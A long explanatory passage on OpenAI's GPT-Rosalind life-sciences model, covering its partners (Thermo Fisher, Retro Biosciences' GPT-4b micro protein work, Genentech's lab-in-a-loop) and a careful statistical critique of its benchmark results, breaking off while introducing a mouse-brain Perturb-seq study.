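Thermo Fisher could bring OpenAI customers. A small biotech company that hires PPD might benefit from OpenAI's models without signing a contract with OpenAI. For now, OpenAI can reach companies this way mainly with its general models, because there are limits on building GPT-Rosalind into products. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer at the time of the agreement, said that Thermo Fisher's position in science gave the two companies an opportunity to get medicine to more people.

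Thermo Fisher must also know a lot about how experiments go wrong, because customers ask it for help when a reagent or instrument doesn't work. Published papers seldom describe such failures, so the company's support records could be valuable for training or testing a model on laboratory troubleshooting. There is no public evidence that Thermo Fisher has shared these records with OpenAI, and some would contain customers' confidential information.

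OpenAI doesn't train on Enterprise data by default, but a customer could agree to share some. Neither organization has published its data-sharing terms with OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell whether either partner gave OpenAI anything beyond feedback and the use of its name.

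## How are Genentech and Retro Biosciences connected to OpenAI's work in biology?

Retro Biosciences, a Silicon Valley startup that aims to add ten healthy years to human life, worked with OpenAI on GPT-4b micro, a protein-design model more than a year older than GPT-Rosalind. Roche's subsidiary Genentech has no known agreement with OpenAI. It relies on its own AI models, computing from NVIDIA, and a research assistant that runs on Anthropic's Claude. No public source shows that either company had early access to GPT-Rosalind.

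### The proteins Retro wanted to improve

A skin cell and a neuron carry the same genes but use different ones. The Yamanaka factors are four proteins (OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC) that change which genes a cell uses. With all four, an adult cell can turn back into a stem cell, which can then become almost any type of cell. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for this discovery.

The natural factors typically convert fewer than 0.1% of cells, and the process can take three weeks or more, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025). Cells from old or sick donors convert even less often, which is a problem for a company that wants to treat diseases of aging.

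Trial and error can test very few of the possible versions of SOX2 and KLF4. SOX2 has 317 amino acids and KLF4 has 513. With 20 choices at each of those 830 positions, there are about 10<sup>1,080</sup> possible pairs of proteins. One academic group tested a few thousand versions of SOX2 and found a handful that worked modestly better, each with three changes.

Design software that starts from a protein's shape is also of limited use here, because large parts of both proteins have no fixed shape and attach briefly to many other proteins.

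### How GPT-4b micro proposed new versions

OpenAI started with a scaled-down version of its general model GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, along with biological text and some data on 3D structures. Many of the training examples included context about a protein, such as a written description, related sequences, or proteins it interacts with.

Retro's chief executive, Joe Betts-Lacroix, explained the reason for training on both text and protein sequences in a September 2025 interview, *Joe Betts-Lacroix on Retro Bio and Its Recent AI Advancement*. He said scientists have recorded much of what they know about proteins in English, so a model that learns from both text and sequences should be able to connect the two.

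A researcher could give the model similar context about SOX2 and ask for new versions with a particular property. The model then generated amino acid sequences, much as ChatGPT continues a sentence. It could use up to 64,000 tokens of context, which OpenAI called unprecedented for a protein sequence model.

During development, larger models and datasets gave predictably better scores on computer tests. OpenAI didn't consider those scores good evidence that a protein model was useful, so it turned to Retro for laboratory tests.

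### What the laboratory found

Retro's scientists worked with human fibroblasts, cells from skin and connective tissue. They first checked their screening method with the natural factors and some SOX2 variants they had designed by hand. They then asked GPT-4b micro for a varied set of SOX2 sequences and tested these in the cells. They looked for markers, molecules that stem cells have and fibroblasts lack.

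More than 30% of the model's SOX2 variants outperformed the natural protein at producing key markers. On average, the model changed over 100 amino acids, about a third of the protein. OpenAI put the usual hit rate in such screens below 10%, but traditional screens change only a few amino acids at a time, so they are a different kind of search.

The scientists then tested the model's variants of KLF4. An earlier attempt by experts to improve KLF4 with single changes had produced one success in 19. Of the model's variants, 14 (nearly 50%) did better than the best combinations from the SOX2 screen, which was a harder standard than beating the natural factors. That implies the scientists tested only about 30 variants, so the true hit rate could be well above or below 50%.

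The largest gains came from combining the best new versions of both proteins. OpenAI reported that the redesigned proteins raised the expression of stem cell markers more than 50-fold over the natural ones. It didn't specify which marker or day the figure refers to, and the day could make a large difference. If 5% of cells in one group have a marker and only 0.1% in the other do, the difference is 50-fold, but it could shrink as the slower group catches up. On day 10, two markers that normally appear late were abundant in cells with the new proteins and undetectable in cells with the natural ones.

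The first experiments had used viruses to deliver the factors to fibroblasts. The partners also tested the proteins using mRNA and a different type of cell, mesenchymal stromal cells, from three donors over 50. Within seven days, more than 30% of the cells had begun to show key stem cell markers, and by day 12 many colonies that looked like stem cells had formed.

More than 85% of these cells had also switched on their own genes for stem cell proteins, including OCT4 and SOX2. This is stronger evidence than finding the two proteins in the cells, because the treatment supplies both. A cell that makes its own can remain a stem cell after the treatment's mRNA has broken down.

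Finally, the scientists showed that the stem cells could develop into all three tissue layers that form in an embryo. Several cell lines also kept normal chromosomes as they multiplied. These checks make it much more likely that the cells were real stem cells, and they are more informative than the 50-fold figure. But three donors is a small sample, and OpenAI did not report that an outside laboratory had repeated the work.

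### What the markers say about rejuvenation

The markers show that a cell is becoming a stem cell. They don't measure its age, though Betts-Lacroix said that fully reprogrammed cells are essentially rejuvenated by most measures of age. But a fully reprogrammed skin cell has become a stem cell, so it can't do a skin cell's job.

Doctors would have to take cells out of the body, turn them into stem cells, grow the type the patient needs, and put those back. Betts-Lacroix said this works only for cells that can return to the body one by one, not for a structured tissue. Retro chose blood-producing stem cells and microglia, the brain's immune cells. Better factors could help a lot with the first step, turning the patient's cells into stem cells. They would give Retro more stem cells sooner, though not necessarily younger ones than the natural factors produce.

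Researchers hope to rejuvenate tissue inside the body through partial reprogramming, which exposes cells to the factors for only a few days so that they regain some features of youth but keep their identity. Contrary Research's May 2026 profile of Retro says scientists worried that full reprogramming in a living animal could cause cancer or organ failure. Faster factors might make partial reprogramming work with a smaller dose, but they might also leave less time to stop before a cell loses its identity. OpenAI and Retro did not report testing this in animals.

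The scientists did test one sign of aging directly, DNA damage. They treated fibroblasts with doxorubicin, a cancer drug that breaks DNA, and then gave the cells either the natural factors, a mix with the new proteins, or a fluorescent protein as a control. A stain for DNA breaks was weaker in the cells that got the new proteins.

The evidence that the new proteins beat the natural ones in this test is thin. OpenAI reported results for two new mixes, and both led to fewer breaks than the control (p = 0.03 and p = 0.01). A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were no real effect. OpenAI gave a p-value for only one of the mixes compared with the natural proteins, and it was 0.04. With two comparisons, at least one value that low would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The test also used damage caused by a drug in a laboratory dish, which differs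 from damage that builds up over decades.

Retro is nevertheless trying to turn the proteins into a treatment. Betts-Lacroix said they worked so well that Retro included them in a filing with the US Food and Drug Administration for one of its planned products. He acknowledged that the immune system might attack proteins that differ so much from natural ones; in some cases the model changed up to 80% of the sequence. He said the safest way to start is to use them on cells outside the body.

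Retro's first human trial, which began in December 2025 with eight people, tests a small molecule rather than these proteins. The molecule, RTR242, is for Alzheimer's disease and is meant to help cells clear out waste. In May, Contrary Research reported that Retro planned to begin trials of its microglia in 2026 and its blood stem cells in 2027.

### Sam Altman's stake in Retro

When Retro announced its first $180 million in 2022, it did not say who had provided the money. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2023) revealed that all of it came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Contrary Research, Altman and Betts-Lacroix make up Retro's board and meet once a week to discuss the company's progress.

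Altman therefore had a personal interest in the experiment's success. Good results could increase Retro's value, and OpenAI's name could help the startup raise money and hire staff. An article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation (2025) made this point when the project became public in January 2025, and noted that Betts-Lacroix had not answered questions about whether Retro was seeking new investment.

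OpenAI said that the collaboration involved no payments. In August, in a note below the results, it disclosed Altman's investment and said that its research team had formed the collaboration. This addresses the suspicion that Altman arranged the project, but the researchers would still have known that their chief executive had a large stake in the partner they chose.

In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026) reported that OpenAI might pay for a drug company's use of its models in return for a royalty on discoveries. Altman said OpenAI had no such partnerships at the time. If that remark covers Retro, OpenAI also had no share in Retro's future drugs, although Altman himself stood to profit from them.

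This is a reason to want confirmation from a laboratory with no stake in the result, though it doesn't mean that the measurements are wrong. In January 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* pointed out that outside scientists could not check the results until the partners published them. The August publication gave many more details but did not list the new proteins' sequences, and OpenAI has not made the model broadly available. An outside group would need at least the sequences to repeat the main experiment.

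### How GPT-4b micro differs from GPT-Rosalind

GPT-4b micro proposes protein sequences, while GPT-Rosalind reasons about evidence in ordinary language and runs other software. Suppose a scientist wants a better version of the protein KLF4. GPT-4b micro could write 30 new sequences, but the scientist would have to decide how to test them. GPT-Rosalind could look up which parts of KLF4 earlier researchers had changed, write a program to compare the 30 sequences, and help plan the experiment. It might also flag a proposed change that removes part of the protein that attaches to DNA.

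GPT-Rosalind could call a protein-design model like GPT-4b micro as one of its tools. The Decoder reported that when GPT-4b micro became public, OpenAI had not decided whether to combine it with its reasoning models or keep it separate. The GPT-Rosalind launch announcement does not mention GPT-4b micro, so it is unclear whether OpenAI reused any of that model's data or methods.

Retro's results with SOX2 and KLF4 show that a specialized OpenAI model could suggest useful proteins to a team that already had a good test for them. They are therefore poor evidence of what Amgen or Moderna could expect from GPT-Rosalind.

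A smaller project at Retro is closer to what GPT-Rosalind does. Betts-Lacroix said ChatGPT was "pretty good" at writing code for PyLabRobot, open-source software that lets different laboratory machines work together. GPT-Rosalind can also write code, so Retro might use it for this, but the company has not announced any such use.

### Genentech's lab in a loop

Genentech uses AI in a cycle it calls the "lab in a loop". Its scientists train a model on laboratory and patient data. The model makes predictions or designs new molecules, the laboratory tests them, and the scientists use the results to retrain the model. Genentech's *Redefining Drug Discovery with AI* says the results are meant to improve the model for all of the company's drug programs, including those that did not produce the data.

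This last step sets the method apart from Retro's experiment, since OpenAI and Retro did not report retraining GPT-4b micro on the SOX2 results before using it to propose KLF4 variants. At Genentech, a failed molecule can also be useful, because the model learns from it what to avoid.

For antibodies, one kind of model generates new sequences and others predict their properties, such as how tightly each will bind. Another program then selects which ones to make, and may include some because they look promising and others because their predicted properties are uncertain, so that the test results will do more to improve the models.

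The abstract of *Lab-in-the-Loop for Drug R&D with AI*, a Genentech talk at ICML, gives the reason for this approach. Chemists could in principle make at least 10<sup>60</sup> different small molecules with drug-like properties, so even the largest company can test almost none of them. According to the abstract, Genentech uses lab-in-the-loop to find targets and develop drugs as well as to design molecules.

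Aviv Regev, who leads Genentech's early research, presented results at an NVIDIA conference in 2024. Buntz (2024), in *Genentech’s lab in the loop aims to tap the power of quantity*, reported that one model was about 54 times better than the company's earlier approach, in which expert chemists chose the molecules to make. Antibodies found with another model, Deep Fitness, bound 10 to 100 times more strongly than those the experts had designed. Buntz does not say how many molecules Genentech tested or what "54 times better" measured.

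Genentech has also used AI in its work on a cancer vaccine candidate that it developed with BioNTech. The vaccine is made individually for each patient, like Moderna's cancer treatments, and algorithms help choose which tumor mutations it targets.

### The companies that supply Genentech's AI

Genentech announced a collaboration with NVIDIA in November 2023, mainly to get more computing power and software for its own models. pharmaphorum's *Roche accelerates AI adoption with NVIDIA deal* reported that the collaboration later expanded to include an "AI factory", which Regev said would provide massive computing power. NVIDIA reportedly had a role in the GPT-Rosalind launch, but that does not connect Genentech to the model.

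Genentech also had a language model for much of the work that GPT-Rosalind does. It worked with AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, to build the gRED (Genentech Research and Early Development) Research Agent, which searches scientific papers and databases. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model that Genentech may since have replaced.

AWS wrote that the agent had cut some tasks from weeks to minutes. Genentech expected it to save more than 43,000 hours of work checking biomarkers, which are measurable signs of a disease or of a drug's effect. The figure, equal to about 21 years of full-time work for one person, is a forecast published by AWS, which sells the service.

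### Where a reasoning model could enter the loop

Before the loop starts, GPT-Rosalind or a similar model could help scientists decide which target to pursue. The gRED Research Agent already does some of the reading for that decision, so Genentech would have to compare the two on its own questions. The possible uses below are inferences from how the loop works, and Genentech has not announced any of them for an OpenAI model.

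A reasoning model could be especially useful between the laboratory test and the retraining. Suppose Genentech makes 200 antibodies and 60 of them fail to bind. If all 60 were on the same plate, and a control antibody that normally binds failed there too, the plate was probably faulty. Retraining on those results would teach the design model to avoid 60 sequences that might be good. A reasoning model could compare the controls, read the laboratory notes, and recommend testing those 60 antibodies again.

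It could also look for the cause of a real failure. For example, it might find that most of the antibodies that clumped together shared an unusual surface patch, then search for papers on similar patches. A scientist could use these findings to change the instructions for the next round.

GPT-Rosalind could not easily replace the design models at the center of the loop, though, because Genentech improves those models by retraining them on its own results. Genentech could include earlier results in a request, but under its default terms, OpenAI would not train GPT-Rosalind on them.

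Genentech may soon need more of this kind of help. In September 2026, Roche outlined plans to develop laboratories that AI would run autonomously, according to dpa-AFX's *Roche Plans Autonomous AI Labs To Accelerate Drug Discovery* (2026). When such a laboratory runs overnight with nobody at the bench, its software would have to catch a faulty plate before the next round begins. Genentech could build this software itself, since Regev said in 2024 that its team was already developing agents and models that could chat about scientific knowledge.

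## How well does the model do the kind of work the partners need?

On most published tests, GPT-Rosalind did somewhat better than the general OpenAI model available at the same time. Its lead was largest in designing reagents for cloning and in troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Its scores in medicinal chemistry and complex genomics were still below 30% in June. OpenAI's general models have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI ran most of these tests itself.

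### The April model on public tests

In April, OpenAI reported results on two public collections of research tasks. In one, BixBench, a model has to explore biological datasets and write code to answer questions about them. A typical job of this kind is finding which genes became more active after a treatment. GPT-Rosalind passed about three in four tasks (a pass rate of 0.751), which OpenAI called the leading result among models with published scores.

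This is close to everyday work at the Allen Institute, but BixBench no longer separates the best models well. *LifeSciBench* (Liu, Ho and colleagues, June 2026), a paper written mostly by OpenAI staff, describes it as "mostly saturated", meaning that leading models already score about as high as they are likely to. Ranking first on it is therefore weak evidence that a model is much better than the next one.

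The other collection, LABBench2, includes finding papers, looking up database records, editing DNA sequences and designing protocols. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on 6 of the 11 kinds of task. That count alone is almost no evidence that GPT-Rosalind is better, because it would win at least 6 half the time if the two models were equally good and never tied.

The size of the gains is more informative. OpenAI said the most notable gain was on CloningQA, in which a model has to design all the DNA pieces and enzymes for a cloning experiment. The parts must fit together, because an enzyme that cuts at the right place is useless if it also cuts in the middle of the gene. The text of OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for the gain and does not say whether anyone tried the designs in a laboratory.

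### Dyno's RNA test and the best of ten tries

BixBench and LABBench2 are public, so a model's training data may have included some of their questions. The test with Dyno Therapeutics avoided this problem by using unpublished RNA sequences. The April model had to predict what sequences do and write new ones, and OpenAI compared its results on both tasks with 57 earlier scores from human experts in AI and biology.

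The best of the model's ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of the experts on prediction and around the 84th on writing sequences. This means that at most two or three of the 57 human scores were higher on prediction, and about nine were higher on writing.

Taking the best of ten tries makes a high score much more likely. If each try has a chance *p* of passing some mark, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. If *p* is 6.7%, that chance is about 50%. A model could therefore have a 50% chance of reaching the 95th percentile in ten tries even though 14 of every 15 submissions fall short.

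If ten human scores were picked at random, each would have a 5% chance of being above the 95th percentile, so at least one would be there 40% of the time. By that standard, the model's prediction result is good but not extraordinary. Its result on writing sequences is less impressive, because the best of ten random human scores would beat the 84th percentile about 83% of the time.

This calculation may underestimate the model. The scores of its ten submissions probably varied less than those of 57 different people, so a single submission would probably have ranked closer to the best one than the calculation implies. The human scores may also have been the best of several attempts. OpenAI would have to publish all ten scores to settle the matter.

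OpenAI also did not explain how it picked the best of the ten submissions. If it graded them all against the laboratory results and kept the winner, it used information that a scientist would not yet have. This matters less for writing sequences, because a laboratory could make all ten sets and keep whichever worked. It matters more for prediction, because a team at Moderna deciding which RNA sequences to make would have ten conflicting forecasts and no way to tell which was right. If the model instead chose its best answer without the laboratory results, the ranking would be a fair guide to what the team could expect.

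### The June model against GPT-5.5

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 differs from GPT-5.5 mainly in its extra training in the life sciences, so the two make an unusually clean comparison. OpenAI reported the scores and the reduction in token use, and its product page advertises the gains per token.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Reduction in tokens | Advertised gain per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | 25.1% | 27.5% | 7.2% | 18.0% |
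| GeneBench | 20.4% | 21.6% | 31% | 53.7% |
| LabWorkBench | 55.8% | 63.2% | 5.3% | 19.6% |

MedChemBench covers turning a molecule into a drug, including reading chemical structures, predicting potency and toxicity, and choosing what to change next. GeneBench poses long genomics problems in which a model must plan an analysis, check data quality, and correct for distortions before it reaches an answer. According to Liu and colleagues, GeneBench uses artificial data built so that only one path leads to the correct number. LabWorkBench tests how well a model predicts the effect of a change to a laboratory protocol.

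The 53.7% gain on GeneBench is the most impressive number on the product page and the easiest to misread, because it measures performance per token, which is the score divided by the number of tokens used. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 21.6 to GPT-5.5's 20.4, or 1.059 times as high, and used 0.69 times as many tokens. Dividing 1.059 by 0.69 gives about 1.53, which matches the reported gain apart from rounding. Even with no improvement in accuracy, using fewer tokens would have given a gain of 45%.

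Using 31% fewer tokens gets a team its answer sooner and lets it afford more analyses, though the money saved also depends on the price per token, which differs between models. These savings are of little use to a scientist who acts on a wrong answer. On GeneBench, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would get about 22 out of 100 problems right, compared with 20 for the general model.

On LabWorkBench, GPT-5.5 missed 44.2% and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 missed 36.8%, so the extra training removed about a sixth of the shortfall. It removed 3% of the shortfall on MedChemBench and under 2% on GeneBench. LabWorkBench is thus the best evidence that specialization helped. Its protocols are also proprietary, so it is unlikely that either model had seen the answers.

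The small differences on the other two tests may be due to chance. On *TxBench-PP*, an outside test of 100 tasks described below, the 95% confidence intervals extended about eight percentage points on either side of each score, even though the developers ran each system three times on every task. Comparing two models on identical questions is more precise, but on a test of similar size, a 1.2-point lead like the one on GeneBench would be hard to distinguish from chance.

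### LifeSciBench, the broadest test

OpenAI built LifeSciBench to cover more of a discovery project than medicinal chemistry and genomics. 173 scientists, all with a PhD and at least two years in the biotechnology or drug industry, wrote its 750 tasks. OpenAI argued in *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) that real research rarely looks like a question about a single fact or a neat prediction problem. Just over half of the tasks come with files, such as microscope images, DNA sequences or tables of measurements.

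The scientists wrote an average of about 25 grading criteria for each task. In one task, the model gets gene activity data from a slice of a patient's cervical tumor. It has to divide the slice into four groups of spots, name the main cell type in each, and recommend one or two targeted therapies. Identifying the groups correctly earns 30 of the 76 points, and the drug targets and treatment advice earn the rest. An answer needs at least 70% of the points to pass, so a model that got every group wrong would fail even if it earned all the other points.

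That rule is sensible, because advice based on a misreading of the tissue would be right only by accident. But it still allows serious omissions. A model could pass with 55 points by earning full marks for the groups and the treatment advice, even if it left out every measurement that supports the choice.

GPT-Rosalind, evidently the June version, ranked first among the five models that Liu and colleagues tested. It earned 57.6% of the points on average but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. On 171 of the 750 tasks, no model gave a passing answer, and on another 90 the best model passed less than a fifth of the time. This suggests that a team at Amgen would often get part of a good answer from GPT-Rosalind. An expert who can spot the missing part would get much more from it than a beginner.

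The reported gain over GPT-5.5 is also small on LifeSciBench. OpenAI's product page advertises 4.42% more performance per token, the lowest figure of the four tests it lists.

The scores also depend on the grader. Joy Jiao told Buntz that GPT-5.5 marked the answers using the experts' criteria. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 was developed from GPT-5.5, and a grader may favor answers in a style like its own, which could have put the two outside competitors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, at a disadvantage. The narrow criteria limit this risk, because style has little effect on a check for whether an answer names a particular protein. Buntz pointed out that the ranking leaves out Anthropic's Claude models. This matters to the Allen Institute, which works with both OpenAI and Anthropic. Jiao said OpenAI would put parts of LifeSciBench, MedChemBench and GeneBench on independent leaderboards.

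For tasks without a verifiable answer, LifeSciBench's reviewers required at least 90% agreement among experts. This makes the grading fairer, but it removes many questions on which good scientists disagree, and the choice of a drug target is often such a question.

### Outside tests of OpenAI's general models

Outside developers have tested the general models that OpenAI used for comparison, and their results help show what those models lacked. *TxBench-PP* (2026) covers decisions in preclinical pharmacology, such as whether a compound reaches its target, whether the target causes the disease, and whether a candidate looks safe enough to continue. Each model works with realistic files in a coding environment, and a fixed procedure rather than an AI judge grades its answers.

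The best of 16 combinations of model and software, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, passed 59.3% of attempts. GPT-5.5 followed with 55.3%, but the gap is too small, given the uncertainty, to show which is better. The developers concluded that no system reliably got these decisions right. If extra training put GPT-Rosalind-5.5 a few points above GPT-5.5, as it did on OpenAI's own tests, it would be about level with Claude on this test.

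The *SMDD-Bench Leaderboard* covers small-molecule drug design. The model being tested can run Python, a structure predictor, and a program that estimates how the body will handle a compound. GPT-5.4 passed 40.2% of tasks overall. Each task took about 23 minutes and cost about $0.78.

The scores behind that average vary widely. GPT-5.4 passed 57.6% of the tasks in lead optimization, which means improving a molecule that already works. It passed 3.8% in scaffold hopping, where a chemist replaces the core of a molecule but keeps its effect, and 1.7% in joining small fragments into one molecule. It solved none of the tasks about finding the points where a molecule should touch its target. On this evidence, a company with a promising molecule had more use for such a model in the spring of 2026 than one still looking for a starting point. The leaderboard checks solutions with software, so even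 a molecule that passes may fail in the laboratory.

### How much does specialization add?

General models have improved more since June than GPT-Rosalind did by specializing. OpenAI published *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* on November 20 and released MedChemBench with it. The public version has 99 problems from 117 papers and patents. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026), among general models, GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, GPT-6 Astra 83.3%, GPT-6.1 Sol 82.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 58.2%.

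The 84.5% score can't be directly compared with GPT-Rosalind-5.5's 27.5%, because OpenAI appears to have changed the test or its scoring between June and November. The June version included retrosynthesis (working out how to make a molecule from simpler ones), but the four parts of the November version do not. The way the grader counts partial answers can also change a score greatly. On LifeSciBench, the same answers score 57.6% by points and 36.1% by passes.

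Within the November test, where the comparison is sound, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. One problem that illustrates the change required the model to assemble a molecule from a central piece and two side groups while keeping a ring of 18 atoms. IT之家's *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra got it right in all ten tries. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, producing a ring of only 15 atoms, and its sister model GPT-5.6 Luna produced two unconnected pieces.

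The high totals come mostly from tasks like this one. Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for building structures but only about half for choosing compounds and for predicting numerical properties. Given its total, those two weak areas can have made up at most about a third of the credit, even if Astra was perfect at everything else. In *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery*, Faisal (2026) called them the decisions that matter most. That is about right for a drug company, because chemists have had software that draws molecules correctly for decades and need help deciding which one to make.

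A problem about PRMT5, a protein that cancer researchers study as a drug target, shows why this work is hard. The model had to predict how strongly three similar compounds would block PRMT5 inside cells, how easily each would cross a cell barrier, and how quickly liver enzymes would break it down. In the experiments, compound 23 worked at a lower dose, but compound 24 crossed the barrier more easily and broke down more slowly, so a chemist has to decide which compound's weakness would be easier to fix in the next round.

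OpenAI cautioned that the results do not show whether a model can discover new drugs or improve laboratory decisions. It also could not rule out that the models had seen the papers and patents during training.

Organizations that still have GPT-Rosalind-5.5, including everyone in the Discovery tier, probably have a model that is worse at medicinal chemistry than the general GPT-6 models, which need no special approval. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 led GPT-5.5 by 2.4 points in June, but the GPT-6 models are far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. A team could test this by giving GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and a GPT-6 model 50 of its own unpublished problems. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 would still be less likely to refuse an advanced biology question.

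GPT-Rosalind-6 is the current standard for the few organizations that have it. Its system card addendum, from October 30, has sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences research, but no separate section on LabWorkBench, where the June model had its best result. The fair comparison is with GPT-6, because most of any gain over the June model could come from the newer general model.

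The addendum's safety tests also include several that resemble legitimate drug research. In one, the model predicts whether altered shells of AAV, a small virus used as a carrier in gene therapies, can still package DNA. Another concerns the function of SHP2, a protein involved in some cancers. The AAV results should interest Dyno and the Allen Institute's Brain Health program.

The large lead of the *PertReason* models over general ones suggests that narrow specialization can add far more than GPT-Rosalind's broad kind. OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 against Ledidi, a free program that improves a DNA sequence step by step. For each of 11 proteins that control gene activity, the model started from 50 random sequences and tried to design DNA that would bind strongly to the protein. OpenAI would have counted beating Ledidi in 80% of cases as a significant ability, but the model fell well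 short of that.

That does not mean Ledidi did better most of the time, and software rather than an experiment scored the sequences. But a team that needs such DNA has little reason to rely on GPT-Rosalind alone when the model could run Ledidi as a tool. If a company has measured a property for several hundred related compounds, a simple statistical model fitted to those measurements may also predict that property for the next compound better than any language model.

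General models can contribute to chemistry without life sciences training. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4, working with a system from the company Molecule.one, found an additive that raised the yield for more than 80% of the starting materials tested.

### The proteins GPT-6 designed

Benchmarks like MedChemBench compare a model's answer with a known one. The protein experiments that OpenAI published on November 24 are more convincing because the answers came from laboratory work done after the model had given its own.

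GPT-6.2's success rate of 10.9% with small proteins was lower than the 19% RFdiffusion achieved in a separate experiment. A specialist model may still be ahead, but the practical difference is smaller than it looks. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one design that binds, a laboratory would need to make 20 designs at the 10.9% rate, or 11 at the 19% rate. For Amgen's automated laboratories, nine extra proteins are a minor cost. However, targets vary, and either method's success rate could be far below its average on a difficult one.

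Specialized models are also improving. Biohub, a research organization, used its new ESMFold2 model to design proteins against five targets in cancer and immunology. The computer search took days, and Biohub then tested the designs in the laboratory. Comparing ESMFold2 properly with GPT-6 would require giving both the same targets and testing all the designs by the same method. GPT-6.2 also relied on specialized models to choose designs, so its 10.9% is partly due to them.

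The June system card describes a test of choosing among designs, which is hard for the specialists too. OpenAI gave GPT-Rosalind-5.5 five similar proteins aimed at the same spot on a target. AlphaFold 2 had rated all five as likely to bind, but only one did in the laboratory, so a random guess would be right one time in five. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on this test. Any skill beyond guessing would save a company like Amgen some failed experiments.

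Besides binding to its target, an antibody drug must remain stable and not clump. The AI drug company Insilico Medicine has a test for these properties, based on six kinds of antibody measurement. 新智元's *GPT-6登顶第一，AlphaFold之后最大震撼，成抗体预测最强AI* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, without specialized tools, scored 37.98, the highest of the models tested. The headline calls it the strongest AI for antibody prediction, but the article quotes an AI researcher, Rim Shayakhmetov, asking what specialized models normally score on the task. Without that number, the result shows only that GPT-6 Astra beat the other models tested.

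This suggests that a company should choose a model for each job separately. OpenAI's best-documented option for protein work is now a general GPT-6 model directing specialist software. For laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-Rosalind-5.5 has a stronger record than the general model it came from.

### Which of the partners' tasks the tests cover

The four April partners have not published lists of tasks for the model, so the second column in this table is inferred from their research and products. The results are for GPT-Rosalind unless the table names another model.

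| Task | Who would need it most | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyzing omics data | Allen Institute, Amgen | BixBench; GeneBench | 0.751 in April; 21.6% in June |
| Predicting and writing RNA | Moderna | Dyno's test | Above 95th and around 84th percentile, best of ten (April) |
| Designing cloning reagents | Thermo Fisher | CloningQA | Ahead of GPT-5.4 (April) |
| Troubleshooting protocols | Thermo Fisher | LabWorkBench | 63.2% (June) |
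| Improving a small molecule | Amgen | MedChemBench | 27.5% (June) |
| Designing a protein that binds | Amgen | OpenAI's laboratory tests | 35 of 322 for GPT-6.2 |
| Weighing mixed evidence | All four | LifeSciBench | 36.1% of tasks passed (June) |
| Choosing a drug target | Amgen, Moderna | No direct test | None |
| Repeating a procedure consistently | Allen Institute | No direct test | None |

The most important gap in the evidence is target choice, since OpenAI's case for the model rests on better early decisions. LifeSciBench includes tasks about hypotheses and relevance to patients, but an expert's opinion of a target doesn't show whether it will succeed in a trial. A developer could test a model on old targets whose outcomes are known, though those outcomes were probably in the model's training data.

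OpenAI has begun to try a way around this with its general models. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes Bio-Probe, a test in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. That is very close to what a drug company wants to know before it pays for an experiment. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not look up the answers. But with 21 results, each one is worth almost five percentage points, and a model would need a large lead before anyone could be confident it was better. A drug company has hundreds of unpublished results and could build a much larger version.

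At the launch, Andy Hickl of the Allen Institute singled out consistency, which average scores don't measure. A model that is right 60% of the time on every question gets the same average as one that is always right on 60% of the questions and always wrong on the rest. The Institute could learn which questions to avoid with the second model, but it would have to check every answer from the first. A test of consistency could be as simple as the ten repeated tries at the 18-atom ring.

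The tests for GPT-Rosalind also give little evidence of how well it handles raw laboratory results. In November, OpenAI introduced a test for this called BioBasicsBench, which has 100 routine tasks, and used it to compare two general models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI noted that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers may miss how ambiguous ordinary results are. A blurred gel from a Thermo Fisher support request would be a fairer test than a figure in a journal.

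LifeSciBench allows a model only one answer, with no questions or corrections. A scientist using GPT-Rosalind in Codex can point out a mistake and have the model try again, so the 36.1% pass rate may understate what the two could do together. The rate could also overstate their results if the scientist trusts a confident answer that a careful grader would have failed.

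## What have users reported since the launch, and how much time could it save?

The most detailed account of GPT-Rosalind in use comes from outside the April group. On October 21, 2026, OpenAI published a study with the startup PerturbAI and the nonprofit institute Scripps Research. Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents working in parallel took 32 minutes to analyze data from a large experiment on mouse brains. They produced leads for new experiments rather than confirmed findings.

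PerturbAI is developing drugs by combining this kind of experiment with AI agents, according to OpenAI's *Decoding Biological Intelligence*, a page for an online event. Like OpenAI, the company therefore has a commercial interest in the result.

### The mouse-brain experiment

The 32 minutes covers only the analysis. *Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* (Shi, Korshunova and colleagues, 2026) described the completed experiment in March, a month before GPT-Rosalind came out.

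Biologists often learn what a gene does by disabling it and watching how the cell responds. They usually do this in a dish, where they cannot see how the many kinds of neuron in a real brain differ. This team worked in living mice and disrupted 1,947 genes, nearly all linked to human disease.

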